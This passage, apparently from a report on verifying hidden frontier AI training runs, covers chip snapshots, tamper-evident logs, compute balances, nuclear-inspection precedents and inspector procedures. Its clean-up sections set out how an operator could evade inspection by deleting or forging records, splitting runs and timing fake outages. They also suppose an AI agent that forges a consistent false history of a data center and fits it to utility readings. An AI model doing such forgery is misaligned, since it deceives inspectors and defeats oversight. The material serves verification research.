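Monfared and colleagues propose tests that need no trusted counter at all. The inspector's computer sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer takes longer. They tried four kinds:

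- **A hash search** has the GPU try many inputs until one produces a suitable hash, which occupies its memory and its general-purpose cores.
- **A sequential puzzle** requires a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra cores can't shorten it.
- **A matrix puzzle** occupies the specialized units that do most of the work in AI models.
- **A memory test** fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a hash that depends on reading it.

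The memory test on an H100 stored 60 GB of random data and requested hashes of it at unpredictable times. When the data was in the server's slower main memory, the response took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model too large to share the GPU's memory with the random data also caused a visible delay.

This leaves an H100 with about 20 GB for anything else. The example run's model and optimizer state would still fit in the free memory of 700 chips, so the memory test would limit how an operator could train but wouldn't prevent training. The other three tests use a lot of power if they run continuously, and they slow legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues haven't set formal thresholds or measured how often the tests would give a wrong result.

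All four tests measure what a GPU is doing now. They could help an inspector confirm that a paused run stays paused, but they can't recover what the chips did last month. A dated series of results could provide evidence about past use if an inspector had started the tests before the run.

### Chips that save snapshots for an inspector

The snapshots that Shavit proposed would build the record into the chip. The full plan works as follows, with "weights" as another word for the model's parameters:

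1. Governments keep a register of which organization owns each AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly stops its work and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. Since a large model is spread over many chips, each copy contains only a piece of it.
3. The firmware calculates a hash of the piece and saves the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
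4. The operator keeps a training transcript for every run, consisting of the settings, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints.
5. The inspector selects chips at random from the register. For each one, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
6. The operator has to provide the weights that match each hash and the transcript of the run that produced them.
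7. A computer that both sides trust picks short sections of the transcript and repeats them. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.
8. If the transcript passes, the same computer checks whether the run broke the rules, for example by exceeding a limit on total operations.

Pausing a run doesn't remove the hashes, and moving it leaves hashes at both sites. The operator can delete the weights and the transcript, but then it can't explain a hash the inspector finds, and Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

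The inspector needs to examine surprisingly few chips. Let f be the share of chips that took part in the run and hold a readable snapshot from it. A randomly chosen chip lacks such evidence with probability 1 − f, and n chips all lack it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips took part in a run and each of those holds a readable snapshot, an inspector who checks 44 chips at random has a 1 − 0.9^44, or about 99%, chance of finding at least one of them. The size of the hall hardly matters, because the result depends on the share of chips involved. For a run on 1% of the chips, the inspector would need to check 459 to have the same chance. If all the chips in the hall had worked on the example run, the inspector would need to check only one.

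The formula holds only if the inspector chooses the chips, the operator produces exactly those chips, and the snapshots exist. If the operator could choose, it would offer clean chips. With today's ordinary GPUs, f is zero, and inspecting all 50,000 would reveal no weights.

The number of chips that hold a snapshot depends on how often they save one. Shavit assumes that each chip saves snapshots at random times, on average once every ten days. The chance that a chip has at least one after T days is then 1 − e^(−T/10), which is 99.7% over the 58.5 days of the example run but only 39% over five days. If 10% of the chips trained for those five days, f would be 3.9%, and the inspector would have to check 115 chips for the same 99% confidence.

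Snapshots from early in a run may not prove a violation. If the limit is 5 × 10^25 operations, the example run is still legal at its halfway point, so only snapshots from the second half show a model that has exceeded the limit. About 95% of the chips would save a snapshot during those last 29 days. An operator that paused just before the limit would leave no such snapshot. Shavit notes that an inspector who wants to catch a run before it finishes can set a lower threshold.

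Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the plan would need worldwide. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year out of ten million. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

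The training transcript is the least certain part, because an operator might invent one that leads to the right weights but hides the forbidden data or the true amount of training. Researchers have defeated some earlier methods for checking such records, and Shavit leaves a reliable method as an open problem. An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended, a trick especially relevant to paused and relocated runs. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin from random weights that the inspector can regenerate from a short code. A run that began from a hidden checkpoint would fail this check.

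The firmware also has to identify which part of the memory contains weights, and whether the chip is running an AI model at all. Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt until there is a reliable way to tell, and an operator could hide training on those chips. Many chips already in use lack the security features the plan needs.

### Sealed logs and counts of operations

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) develops these ideas into a design called FlexHEG. It adds a small, openly documented processor that monitors the accelerator, and an enclosure that shows or reacts to tampering. In one version, the processor stores hashes of random memory snapshots, as in Shavit's plan, and may also log the accelerator's network traffic and the programs it runs.

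The operator could keep the detailed log on site and hand it over only after an incident. Alternatively, regulators could receive it after a delay, once its secrets had lost most of their value. Petrie and Aarne point out that an inspector with an improved classifier could apply it to old logs. An operator whose disguise worked at the time would therefore still risk being caught later.

A more ambitious version counts the operations behind each piece of data. Every accelerator's monitoring processor keeps a list of the accelerators that have contributed to its data and how many operations each has performed. When it sends data, it attaches the list. The receiver adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher number when an accelerator appears on both.

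Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which correctly add up to 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB.

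This count would miss the work behind a checkpoint brought in from outside, because that work wouldn't be on the list. The design therefore hashes all incoming data and requires either an auditor's confirmation of its origin or a long delay before the accelerators can use it. At the second site of a relocated run, the 14 TB checkpoint would arrive as unexplained data. If the only safeguard were a delay, a patient operator could wait it out, but training would take longer. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each workload must stop at 10^26 operations, and another workload can't use its results for three months. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take at least 30 months.

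Only parts of such a system existed when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. They describe a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on software that uses security features in existing processors to sign a record of how a model was trained. Nvidia's early version of the required protection worked only within one server, and the company didn't claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still ended by asking whether anyone could build the protected hardware their classifier needs.

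Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to the main chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers started work. Adding devices to existing servers could be faster, but the logs would still only cover use after installation.

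## Which traces survive a deliberate clean-up?

An operator with administrator rights over every system in its data center can delete nearly all the detailed records of a training run. It has much less control over the utility's meter readings, the wear on its hardware, and anything an inspector fixed in advance. How much survives depends on how long the operator has to prepare and whether it only destroys evidence or also fabricates it.

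### Kinds of clean-up

Deleting records is the fastest way to clean up. It leaves nothing for an inspector to read, but it often leaves a gap with suspicious dates. Falsification fills the gap with altered or invented entries so that the inspector sees nothing odd, but if the inspector detects it, it is evidence of deception as well as of the run. Replacing hardware parts removes counters that no command can reset, but the new parts have different serial numbers and create purchase records.

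A cover workload is other computation, such as real inference for customers or a dummy load, that provides an innocent explanation for the hall's activity. Starting one after the pause doesn't change the readings taken during the training run.

### Hours, weeks, or planned from the start

With six hours' notice of an inspection, an operator could copy the checkpoint elsewhere, erase the drives, delete the job history and restart every server. That isn't enough time to replace much hardware or write two months of convincing logs, so the inspector would easily see that someone had just emptied the site. The utility's readings would show the load falling soon after the announcement, and drive records might show that thousands of drives were erased on the same afternoon. An honest operator could also erase drives before a visit to protect customers' data, which gives a dishonest one an excuse.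 An agreement could remove that excuse by forbidding erasure after notice.

If the operator had three weeks of notice, a disturbance recorder that keeps 20 days of data would have none left from the run, unless the inspector sent a preservation request along with the notice. The operator would also have time to replace 2,000 drives. Replacing 50,000 accelerators would be harder, because they would cost $1.25 billion at an assumed $25,000 each, and the operator would still have to put the old ones somewhere.

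A longer clean-up also tends to involve more people. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programs depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. If each accomplice independently had a 2% chance of reporting the clean-up, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with ten people and 87% with a hundred. A state that can threaten everyone involved could make these chances much lower.

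An operator that plans the concealment before the run starts can prevent many traces by keeping few records, entering false ones from the first day, and running the training alongside real customer work. This may be expensive, since hiding the iteration cadence makes training less efficient. The operator also has to obtain the chips and power without attracting attention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies chips and data centers as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

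Enough chips for a run of this size could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to their owners, and expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The example run would need 5% of that remaining million. They think a facility equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but can't rule out that one exists.

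Electricity is a tighter constraint. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that a hidden cluster needs a host that uses at least five times as much power, because a smaller host's electricity bill would reveal the cluster. At 70 MW, the example run would need a 350 MW host. Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 MW or more, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

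Splitting the run makes each part easier to hide. With the training method Parshall considers, each site needs a full copy of the model in its chips' memory. The example run's 14 TB state requires 175 H100s, so the operator could divide the 50,000 chips among about 285 sites. At Parshall's figure of roughly 1.6 kW per chip with cooling, each site would draw about 280 kW, which could be hidden in the load of a factory or office complex using 1.4 MW. Grid readings wouldn't reveal such a site directly. But the operator would need 285 hosts, and people at each one might notice.

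### Why some traces survive

The most useful surviving traces are records that outside parties hold. The utility's readings are the best example because the grid measures the same energy at several points, so someone who persuaded a utility employee to alter one meter's history would also have to alter the readings upstream. Carriers, chip makers and maintenance contractors hold other records, and former employees remember what they worked on.

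All of this assumes that the other party is independent of the operator. If the operator is a state body, its government may also control the utility and the carrier, and may be able to silence the staff. The inspector would then have to rely on records held outside the country, such as satellite images and a foreign manufacturer's repair files.

Other traces survive because they are physical changes that nobody can reverse, or counts in permanent memory that ordinary commands can't reset. Remapped memory rows, lifetime error counts and drive write totals stay until someone removes the part. But these traces are the least useful for working out what the computation was for.

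Finally, a trace can survive because somebody committed to it before the clean-up, for example by recording hashes of network traffic or of the weights in a chip's memory. This would be the strongest evidence, but the equipment would have to be installed before the run, and today's data centers don't have it.

In the table, M means measured, D means documented in a specification, manual, rule or published design, and I means inferred. The last three columns are all inferred and assume that the operator does what is practical in the time available.

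| Trace | Who controls it | What removes it | What removal leaves behind | Survives hours of notice? | Survives weeks of notice? | Survives a planned concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's 15-minute readings | utility, grid operator (D) | running on unmetered power from the start (I) | fuel deliveries (I), visible turbines (D) | yes | yes | yes, unless the site makes its own power |
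| Fast power recording at the grid connection | utility, or the operator at a large campus (D) | expiry after about 20 days (D); load smoothing (M) | nothing after expiry (I); battery logs or job settings after smoothing (I) | yes, if the utility owns it | only with an early preservation request | rarely |
| Cooling logs | operator, sometimes a contractor (I) | deletion or editing (I) | a gap, or a mismatch with power and weather (I) | contractor's copy only | contractor's copy only | contractor's copy only |
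| Job and monitoring records | operator (D) | deletion (D); false labels (I) | a gap, or a mismatch with outside records (I) | no | no | no |
| Repair and warranty files | manufacturer, contractor (I) | using spare parts from stock (I) | few returns for so large a hall (I) | yes | yes | partly |
| Switch counters and traffic history | operator (D) | restart, clear command or deletion (D) | restart times (D), a gap (I) | no | no | no |
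| Carrier's traffic counts | carrier (I) | expiry, or carrying the data out by hand (I) | door logs and drive counters (I) | yes | probably | no, if the data leaves by hand |
| Checkpoints, code and logs on drives | operator (D) | erasing the drives (D) | dated erase entries (D) | forgotten copies only | forgotten copies only | forgotten copies only |
| Drive write totals | drive's firmware (D) | replacing the drives (I) | new serial numbers, few powered hours (I) | yes | no | no |
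| GPU energy counters | operator (D) | reloading the driver (D) | low totals on every chip (I) | no | no | no |
| GPU lifetime errors and memory repairs | the chip (D) | replacing the boards (I) | purchase records, missing chips (I) | yes | mostly | mostly |
| Staff memories | the people themselves (I) | pressure or loyalty (I) | absent staff, conflicting accounts (I) | yes | yes | yes, but with fewer witnesses |
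| Network hashes and chip snapshots | inspector or protected hardware (D) | nothing, once committed (D) | originals that the operator can't produce (D) | yes, where installed | yes, where installed | yes, where installed |

Job records and checkpoints, which could show whether the work was training, are among the easiest traces to remove.

### Why a false history is harder than an empty one

Falsifying evidence is harder than deleting it. Both require access to each record, but falsified records must also agree with each other and with copies the operator can't change.

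Suppose the operator of the example run wants to claim that two fifths of the hall stood empty. During the run, the racks drew 59 MW, and cooling and electrical losses took another 11 MW, for a total of 70 MW. The operator scales the rack meters' history down to 35 MW and deletes the jobs from the supposedly empty part, so that its rack and job records agree.

The utility's record still shows 70 MW. Subtracting the 35 MW leaves 35 MW for cooling and losses, which actually used 11 MW. Over 58.5 days, the extra 24 MW adds up to 34 GWh. A half-percent error in the utility's meter would explain only about 0.5 GWh of that.

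The operator could raise the recorded cooling power to close the gap. But the cooling plant would then appear to use a watt to remove each watt of heat, up from about a fifth of a watt before the run. To explain that, the operator would have to invent a cooling fault, forge repair tickets, and find a contractor willing to confirm them.

Parshall calls this kind of comparison an energy balance, because the readings of all the downstream meters must add up to the upstream meter's reading, apart from losses. On the Caltech campus, two meters, one on each side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. Rack meters may not agree as closely, and some equipment in the building may have no meter. An inspector should therefore first find out how large the discrepancy was before the run.

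The method has worked against people hiding their electricity use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year. The utility, BC Hydro, located them by comparing readings from about 9,000 devices, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20–40 kW, a tiny fraction of the example run's load. But the growers were bypassing their meters, and they couldn't edit the utility's records or offer a plausible legal use for the power.

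Falsifying the records thoroughly by hand would be slow. If each of the example run's roughly 1,400 interruptions left an entry in six systems, such as the scheduler, the network manager and the rack meters, an administrator would have to change about 8,400 entries. At two minutes each, that would take about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. One person also seldom has access to all of these systems or knows every record they keep.

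An automated agent with the same access could probably make the changes in hours. It could also invent a single history of the hall and generate every log from it, which would keep the logs consistent far more reliably than editing each one. The operator would need fewer accomplices, so fewer people could later report the clean-up. It is unclear how well current AI agents would do this, but an inspector shouldn't count on finding careless mistakes.

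The agent could even fit its story to the utility's readings, because customers can usually download them. It might present the 70 MW as two months of busy inference, with every sudden drop at the right time. The story would still have to agree with evidence the agent couldn't see, such as the carrier's traffic counts, a manufacturer's repair files or a former engineer's recollections. The inspector should therefore get the operator's full account before revealing what outside evidence it has.

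### Logs that reveal later changes

Tamper-evident logging makes a log difficult to alter unnoticed. The basic technique is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the entry before it. In the notation of *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, the hash of record number i is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the content of the record, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 41 describes a training job, and an administrator later changes "training" to "inference". The hash of entry 41 changes, so it no longer matches the value used to calculate the hash of entry 42. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) notes that altering a past record invalidates the ones that follow. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version with a program that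 recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

A hash chain offers little protection against the operator if only the operator holds it. The operator could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer seconds even for millions of entries. Someone outside therefore needs a copy of a recent hash.

*Mandato* does this with regular checkpoints of the log (unrelated to a model's checkpoints). The software hashes the entries of a batch in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until only one hash is left, called the Merkle root. Altering any entry in the batch changes the root. An outside time-stamping service signs the root together with the date. The root is typically only 32 bytes long, and a company could share it without revealing anything useful about the entries. If the operator sends a root every hour, it can rewrite at most the last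 hour of the log without contradicting a signed time stamp.

A public log can serve the same purpose. Certificate Transparency, which records the security certificates of websites, lets anyone check that entries have only been added to the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends this kind of log because it makes both later deletions and changes detectable.

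Hashes and time stamps do not prevent the operator from destroying the log. Write-once storage makes this harder because files on it cannot be changed or deleted before a set date. The operator could still smash the drives, but the signed time stamps would show that a log had existed, and the operator would have to explain its loss.

None of these methods prevents a false entry at the time of the event. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only to prove that a record existed and has not changed. If the scheduler labels a training job as customer inference on the day it starts, the chain preserves the false label. The trusted power meter that Kimpson and colleagues assume has the same limit.

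The operator could also stage an outage to explain a gap in a log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out that the operator controls when connections break and hardware "fails", and could time these failures to send hidden messages. The paper suggests looking for suspicious failure rates, which might expose both tricks.

Tamper-evident logs would still make a planned concealment harder. The operator would have to record any false entries during the run, before it knew what other evidence the inspector would find, and couldn't change them later. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement between the United States and China in which operators must produce such records and a joint secretariat compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring, which could expose false entries.

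### What nuclear inspectors found after clean-ups

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with sites that were altered before they could be sampled. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors collect environmental samples, for instance by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories search the samples for microscopic uranium particles. A particle's mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of uranium) shows whether it comes from enriched material.

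One such site was the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. The IAEA issued several reports on it in 2003, all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. According to the June report, Iranian officials said in February that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but had never used nuclear material. They refused a visit at first, then opened part of the workshop in March and all of it in May.

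Inspectors took samples there between August 9 and 12. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, they noticed "considerable modification of the premises" since March, and the agency warned that this might affect the results. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory.

The samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and high-enriched uranium that didn't match Iran's declared inventory, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. Five weeks after the IAEA discussed the results with Iran on September 16, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The tests also explained why 1.9 kg of the gas was missing from two cylinders. Inspectors had noticed in March that one of the cylinders was lighter than declared, and Iran had blamed leaking valves.

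The particles alone didn't prove that Iran had enriched uranium at the workshop. Iran said they came from imported centrifuge parts, and a later IAEA report attributes similar particles found in Iran to such parts. But IAEA experts had also undermined Iran's account by concluding that it couldn't have developed its centrifuges to that level without testing them with the gas.

The second case is Turquzabad, an open-air warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that satellite images showed items leaving the site in July and August 2018, and scraping and landscaping from early November. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of natural uranium that human activity had produced. Further analysis also found low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium.

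The table adds three other Iranian sites, based on the IAEA's reports and *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

| Site | Alteration | Samples taken | Man-made or enriched uranium particles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | modified between March and August 2003 | August 2003 | yes |
| Lavisan-Shian | levelled in late 2003 and early 2004 | none | unknown |
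| Varamin | most buildings demolished in 2004 | 2020 | yes |
| Turquzabad | containers removed and ground scraped in 2018 and early 2019 | February 2019 | yes |
| Marivan | buildings demolished from July 2019 | 2020 | yes |

At Varamin, the particles remained 16 years after the demolition. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples taken in Syria in 2024 contained uranium particles at a location connected with a reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But a clean-up can succeed. Iran cleaned Lavisan-Shian so thoroughly that the IAEA saw no value in another visit, and Albright and colleagues write that Iran refused access to the rubble it had hauled away. The table doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out any site that nobody suspected.

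In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran denies having sanitized any of the four sites that the IAEA has investigated since 2019. It calls the earthworks at Turquzabad a minor alteration by a tenant and attributes the particles found there and at Varamin to sabotage. The IAEA's governing board rejected this account in a June 2025 resolution, finding Iran in non-compliance and citing "extensive sanitization". The board also noted that the items removed from Turquzabad were still missing, and the particles found there showed only that nuclear material had been present, not where it went.

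### Why digital records have no equally stubborn residue

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns against borrowing too freely from nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards track nuclear material, and AI training consumes nothing comparable. Work with uranium sheds particles that settle in cracks and soil. Cleaning can move these particles but can't change their isotopes, so a single one can still show what kind of uranium was present.

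Training leaves no material residue. The model exists as electric charges, which the equipment can rewrite, and the heat that leaves the building carries no information about the calculation. Lasting changes, such as transistor wear, would look much the same whether the chips had run training or inference.

The nearest equivalent to uranium particles left in a cleaned warehouse is probably a file the operator forgot, such as compiled training code on a server's local drive. If the clean-up failed on one server in a thousand, about six of the example run's 6,250 servers would still have the code, and the chance that all of them were clean would be only 0.2%. But the operator has a list of its servers and can check each one, which isn't possible with uranium particles.

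## How could an inspector show that a large run took place?

A file the operator forgot to delete could prove that a large run took place, but an inspector can't count on finding one. The inspector would probably have to rely on several weaker records that agree with each other and contradict the operator's account. The order of the work matters because some records disappear within hours, and the operator can change its story to fit whatever it learns the inspector already has. The inspector could set the order by how long each record lasts and who can change it, though this approach is untested on a real site.

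### Securing the records

The inspector should approach outside parties before the operator hears about the inspection. The utility can supply a year of interval data, which shows the site's normal load as well as its load in the suspicious months. The inspector should immediately ask the owner of any disturbance recorder to preserve the recording of the run before it expires, and then contact network carriers and the manufacturers that handle returned parts. If one government controls both the operator and the utility, a request to the utility may warn the operator, so the inspector should send it only on arrival at the site.

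Inside the data center, the most perishable records come first:

1. Forbid restarts, driver reloads, drive erasures and changes to retention settings.
2. Copy the Kubernetes events, which last an hour by default, and look for suspended jobs that still have a model in memory.
3. Read the GPUs' energy counters and the switches' port counters, which a restart would clear.
4. Copy the monitoring database and the network manager's traffic history.
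5. Copy the drives' health and event logs, the file lists and any snapshots.
6. Export the scheduler's records for all clusters and dates, including duplicates and archive files.

The operator's staff will probably have to type the commands, since they know the systems and the operator won't give an outsider administrator rights. The inspector can watch and repeat some of the readings on randomly chosen servers with separate software. Both sides then sign a list of hashes of the copied data, so neither can alter the copies later without the other noticing. The copies can stay in a sealed cabinet in the operator's building.

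### Counting the chips

The number of chips determines how much work the site could have done, and outsiders can misjudge that number badly. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) ("The balance doesn't add up") relays a Guardian investigation, which found from internal documents that Microsoft was running 2.2 million AI accelerators, half as many as experts had predicted. An error that large would make a compute balance useless, so the inspector has to count the chips at the site.

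The count should include when each chip arrived and whether any have left. A chip installed on day 40 of the 58.5 days could have contributed only 18.5 days of work. An operator that listed 50,000 chips but left out another 10,000 would have 14 million extra chip-hours, a fifth more than it declared. The inspector can compare the serial numbers with purchase records, check a random sample in the racks, and look for racks that aren't on the list.

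### The compute balance

Suppose the operator says that the hall served customers for the 58.5 days and that this inference took 3 × 10^25 operations. The 50,000 chips could supply 70.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe a way to convert declared operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

An H100 can perform about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour at peak speed. If the inference ran at 30% of that speed, it would account for 28.1 million chip-hours, or 40% of the total, and leave 42.1 million unexplained.

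The result depends heavily on the assumed share of peak performance. Baker and colleagues note that this share can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

| Share of peak during inference | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.1 million (30%) | 49.1 million (70%) |
| 30% | 28.1 million (40%) | 42.1 million (60%) |
| 25% | 33.7 million (48%) | 36.5 million (52%) |
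| 12% | 70.2 million (100%) | none |

If tests on similar servers narrowed the range to 25–40%, and the total supply of chip-hours were uncertain by 2%, the remainder would lie between 35 and 51 million chip-hours. But the operator could say that its servers achieved only 12%, and then the same inference work would fill the whole period. That could be true, because chips generating text often sit waiting for data from memory. The inspector should therefore ask for the serving software and its settings, and measure the software's speed on a few of the operator's own servers with realistic requests.

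Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume an operator is efficient, so that nobody can hide chip-hours by claiming to be inefficient. That assumption can make an honest but inefficient operator look guilty. They suggest that inspectors assume a level of efficiency achievable in practice rather than an extreme figure, and that operators get help reaching it, possibly with compensation for shared technology.

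An inspector could also build the balance by estimating the total operations from power measurements, or by checking that each chip's power and traffic matched a declared type of work. Both methods are hard to apply to an old run, because the energy per operation varies and few sites keep such detailed recordings. The chip-hour method needs only the number of chips, the dates and a description of the work.

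At the example run's speed, the chips could have performed between 5.0 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 operations in the unexplained chip-hours, which is less than the complete run. If the declared inference was genuine, the site could have done only part of the run in this period, and the inspector should look at earlier months and other sites. If the operator invented the inference, the site could have done the whole run. The inspector therefore has to test the declared work as carefully as the unexplained chip-hours, for example by choosing stored requests at random and re-running them.

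### Putting the records on one timeline

Each system has its own clock and may use a different time zone, so the inspector has to align the records before comparing them. A power cut that appears in all of them is a convenient reference point. These invented entries show how the pause in the example run might look after the alignment:

| Time | Record | Who keeps it | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:17–12:21 | file system | operator | 14 TB of new files |
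| 12:21 | scheduler | operator | a user cancels a job on 6,250 nodes |
| 12:15–12:30 | billing meter | utility | the load averages 37 MW, down from 70 MW |
| 12:22–12:45 | cooling log | operator | the return water gets steadily cooler |
| 14:05–14:24 | traffic counts | carrier | 14 TB leaves the site |

Given an idle load of 15 MW, the utility's average implies that the job stopped at 12:21, which matches the scheduler's record to the minute, even though the utility knew nothing about the job.

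A stronger test is to compare the times of the run's roughly 1,400 restarts with drops in power. Suppose one-minute power readings show 1,400 sharp drops, and the inspector counts a restart as a match if it falls within a minute of a drop. The drops and their neighboring minutes cover about 5% of the 58.5 days, so roughly 70 restarts would match by chance. If 1,200 match, the restart times and the power readings almost certainly come from the same activity.

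The inspector can check how many matches to expect by chance by shifting either the scheduler's log or the power record by several hours and counting the matches again. If the number of matches is highest after a shift of seven minutes, one of the clocks was probably seven minutes off. A forger who generated the scheduler's log from the power readings would pass this test, so the test is most useful when the operator never had access to the power record.

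### Innocent explanations for the remainder

The unexplained 42 million chip-hours could have several causes other than an undeclared run. Each of them predicts different traces.

| Explanation | What should support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | low energy use | a utility record near 98 GWh |
| More inference than declared | bills, payments and outgoing traffic | constant heavy traffic between groups of chips |
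| Synthetic-data generation | large stores of generated text | no such text, and exchanges the size of gradients |
| Experiments | many jobs of different sizes, with different owners | one chain of similar jobs on 6,250 nodes |
| Reinforcement learning | generated answers with scores, and frequent transfers of new weights | a long record of falling error on fixed text |

Some idle time is normal. Dean and Larsen count spare servers, downtime and new racks that haven't started work, and their example disclosure puts the total at 7%. In the example hall, that would explain 4.9 million chip-hours. If all the remaining chip-hours had been idle at 0.3 kW per chip, the site would have used about 52 GWh. A utility record of 98 GWh is 46 GWh higher, so the inspector could rule out the possibility that the chips were idle for all of that time.

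Traffic from inference for outside customers should appear in the carrier's counts. Cankaya estimates that a hall of this size sends out about 150 gigabits a second when all of it is serving customers, and 60 when only 40% is. Traffic from inference for the operator's own staff may never leave the building. In that case, the inspector would need the list of internal users and could ask them what they were doing.

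Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in later training. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the remainder would produce about 300 trillion tokens, nearly 18 times the training data of the example run. At four bytes each, they would take up 1.2 PB. An operator that used so much computing on this text would normally have kept a good part of it and should be able to show it to the inspector.

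Experiments are harder to distinguish from a run that the operator deliberately divided into smaller jobs. About 4,200 experiments of 10,000 chip-hours each would explain the remainder. Real experiments vary in size, and some fail or lead nowhere. In a divided run, each job starts from the checkpoint that the previous one saved. Seferis and Fist add up related jobs for this reason, and checkpoint sizes and start times could help an inspector decide which jobs are related.

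Reinforcement learning is training, so it is an innocent explanation only if the rules permit it. Generating synthetic data is not an innocent explanation either if the operator means to use the data in a forbidden run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in how to count compute could create loopholes. An inspector and an operator who count compute differently could agree on every log entry and still disagree about whether the total exceeded 10^26 operations.

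Companies can also move part of the work to another firm's account. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that an outside firm could use a company's model to generate synthetic data or practice answers for reinforcement learning, then send them back to the company. The site's records would list the firm as a paying customer. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. To check this, an inspector would have to follow the data after it left the inference service.

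The job may also have been non-AI work, such as a weather simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the program's code or designing a re-run test for that kind of work. For an old job, the operator would need to have kept the code, the inputs and some of the results.

### Questioning the staff

Interviews are most useful once the inspector has a timeline and can ask about particular days. An engineer who can describe the inference service in general may not know why 6,250 servers stopped at 12:21 on a Tuesday. The inspector should still ask for a staff list on the first day and require that the people on it remain available.

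Baker and colleagues say that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and suggest asking each one to check the declarations about their own work, since even someone unaware of a hidden run may notice a false declaration. The employee would read the declarations on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. The inspector would see only a hash, to confirm that the employee read the same declarations the operator submitted.

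Employees who talk to an inspector need protection from their employer. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building the inspector controls, all for the same length of time, so that a longer visit doesn't reveal a whistleblower. Rewards might encourage reports but also invite false ones, so the inspector would pay only when other evidence confirmed the allegation. An operator might send impostors or people it had coached. If the accomplices were loyal enough and teams shared little enough information, all the accomplices might lie successfully, so consistent denials are only weak evidence of innocence.

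### Combining the evidence

Likelihood ratios give the inspector a consistent way to add up weak evidence. The inspector begins with prior odds, an estimate of how likely a hidden run was before looking at the evidence, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each piece:

final odds = prior odds × LR1 × LR2 × LR3 × LR4

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 20, about a 5% chance, and the inspector has these four findings. The ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

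| Finding | Who keeps the record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The site used far more energy than its declared work needed | utility | 3 |
| Groups of chips exchanged heavy traffic for weeks | operator | 4 |
| The scheduler lists a long chain of similar jobs on 6,250 nodes | operator | 5 |
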